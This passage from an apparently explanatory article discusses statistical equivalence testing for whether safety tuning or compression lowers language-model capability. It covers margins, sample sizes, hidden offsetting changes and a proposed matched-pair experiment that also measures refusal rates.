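| Difference with safety examples | −0.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 90% interval | −1.8 to +0.7 | −3.7 to +2.7 |
| Equivalent within two points | Yes | Not shown |

Neither test finds a significant difference, but only the longer one rules out a loss of more than two points. If the researchers care only about losses, they can just check that the lower end of the interval is above −2. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a stricter 95% interval, which the longer test would only just pass.

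The choice of equivalence margin matters as much as the calculation. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean puzzles and considered differences of up to ten points equivalent. Four of the 12 models had statistically significant differences, but none was larger than 4.8 points, so all 12 passed. Ten points would be far too wide for measuring a safety tax, since many users would care about a five-point loss in maths. Researchers who can't agree on a margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. The smallest margin for the longer test above would be about 1.8 points.

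A comparison on GSM8K needs about 1,640 questions, more than the benchmark has, for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within two points, if the models really are equal and disagree at the typical rate. Singh calculates 1,184, but that formula gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of success. Both have to succeed, so 1,184 questions give only about a 60% chance. The disagreement rate comes from compressed copies. Two separately trained models probably disagree more often, so comparing them would take even more questions.

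Such tests are still rare, at least in work on compression. Singh examined 16 claims from papers, model descriptions and vendors' documentation that a compressed model was as good as the original. None had a numerical margin set in advance. Singh doesn't call any of them false, but readers can't tell how large a loss the evidence behind them rules out.

Equal scores can also hide changes that cancel out. Of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, 145 had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. A model modified to remove refusals could likewise keep its average score while getting better at some questions and worse at others.

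### A convincing experiment

A convincing test of whether safety tuning reduces capability would compare matched pairs in the following way:

1. Researchers start from base models of at least three sizes in the same family, such as 8, 30 and 70 billion parameters. They put both versions at each size through the full post-training recipe, because a loss might appear only during preference training or reinforcement learning.
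2. One version learns from safety examples. The other gets ordinary examples of similar length from the same teacher model, so that both have the same amount of training. The researchers search the rest of the data for refusals and remove them from both versions.
3. They repeat each run with several seeds and publish every result. Showing equivalence within a margin of m points takes roughly 2(2.93σ/m)² runs of each version for an 80% chance of success, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With a two-point margin and Tülu's 1.3-point standard deviation at 70 billion parameters, the formula gives about 7.3, so they would need eight.
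4. They test every model uncompressed in the same harness, with several prompt formats and several answers per question. The tests include maths, programming, general knowledge and agent tasks, with enough newly written questions to detect a loss as small as the margin.
5. They record correct answers, wrong answers, refusals and unreadable or unfinished answers separately. They also measure refusals on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) separates helpful answers, unhelpful answers, partial refusals and full refusals, which would be a good starting point.
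6. Before training, they publish the margin, the main tests and the planned analysis. Afterwards, they release the answer to every question so that others can repeat the paired comparisons.

The refusal results show whether the capability comparison is informative. If both versions refuse harmful requests about equally often, the safety examples changed little, and we would expect similar capability scores. If the refusal rates differ widely and the whole interval for the capability difference lies within the margin at every model size, the researchers can conclude that safety tuning in that recipe lowers capability by less than the margin on the skills they tested.
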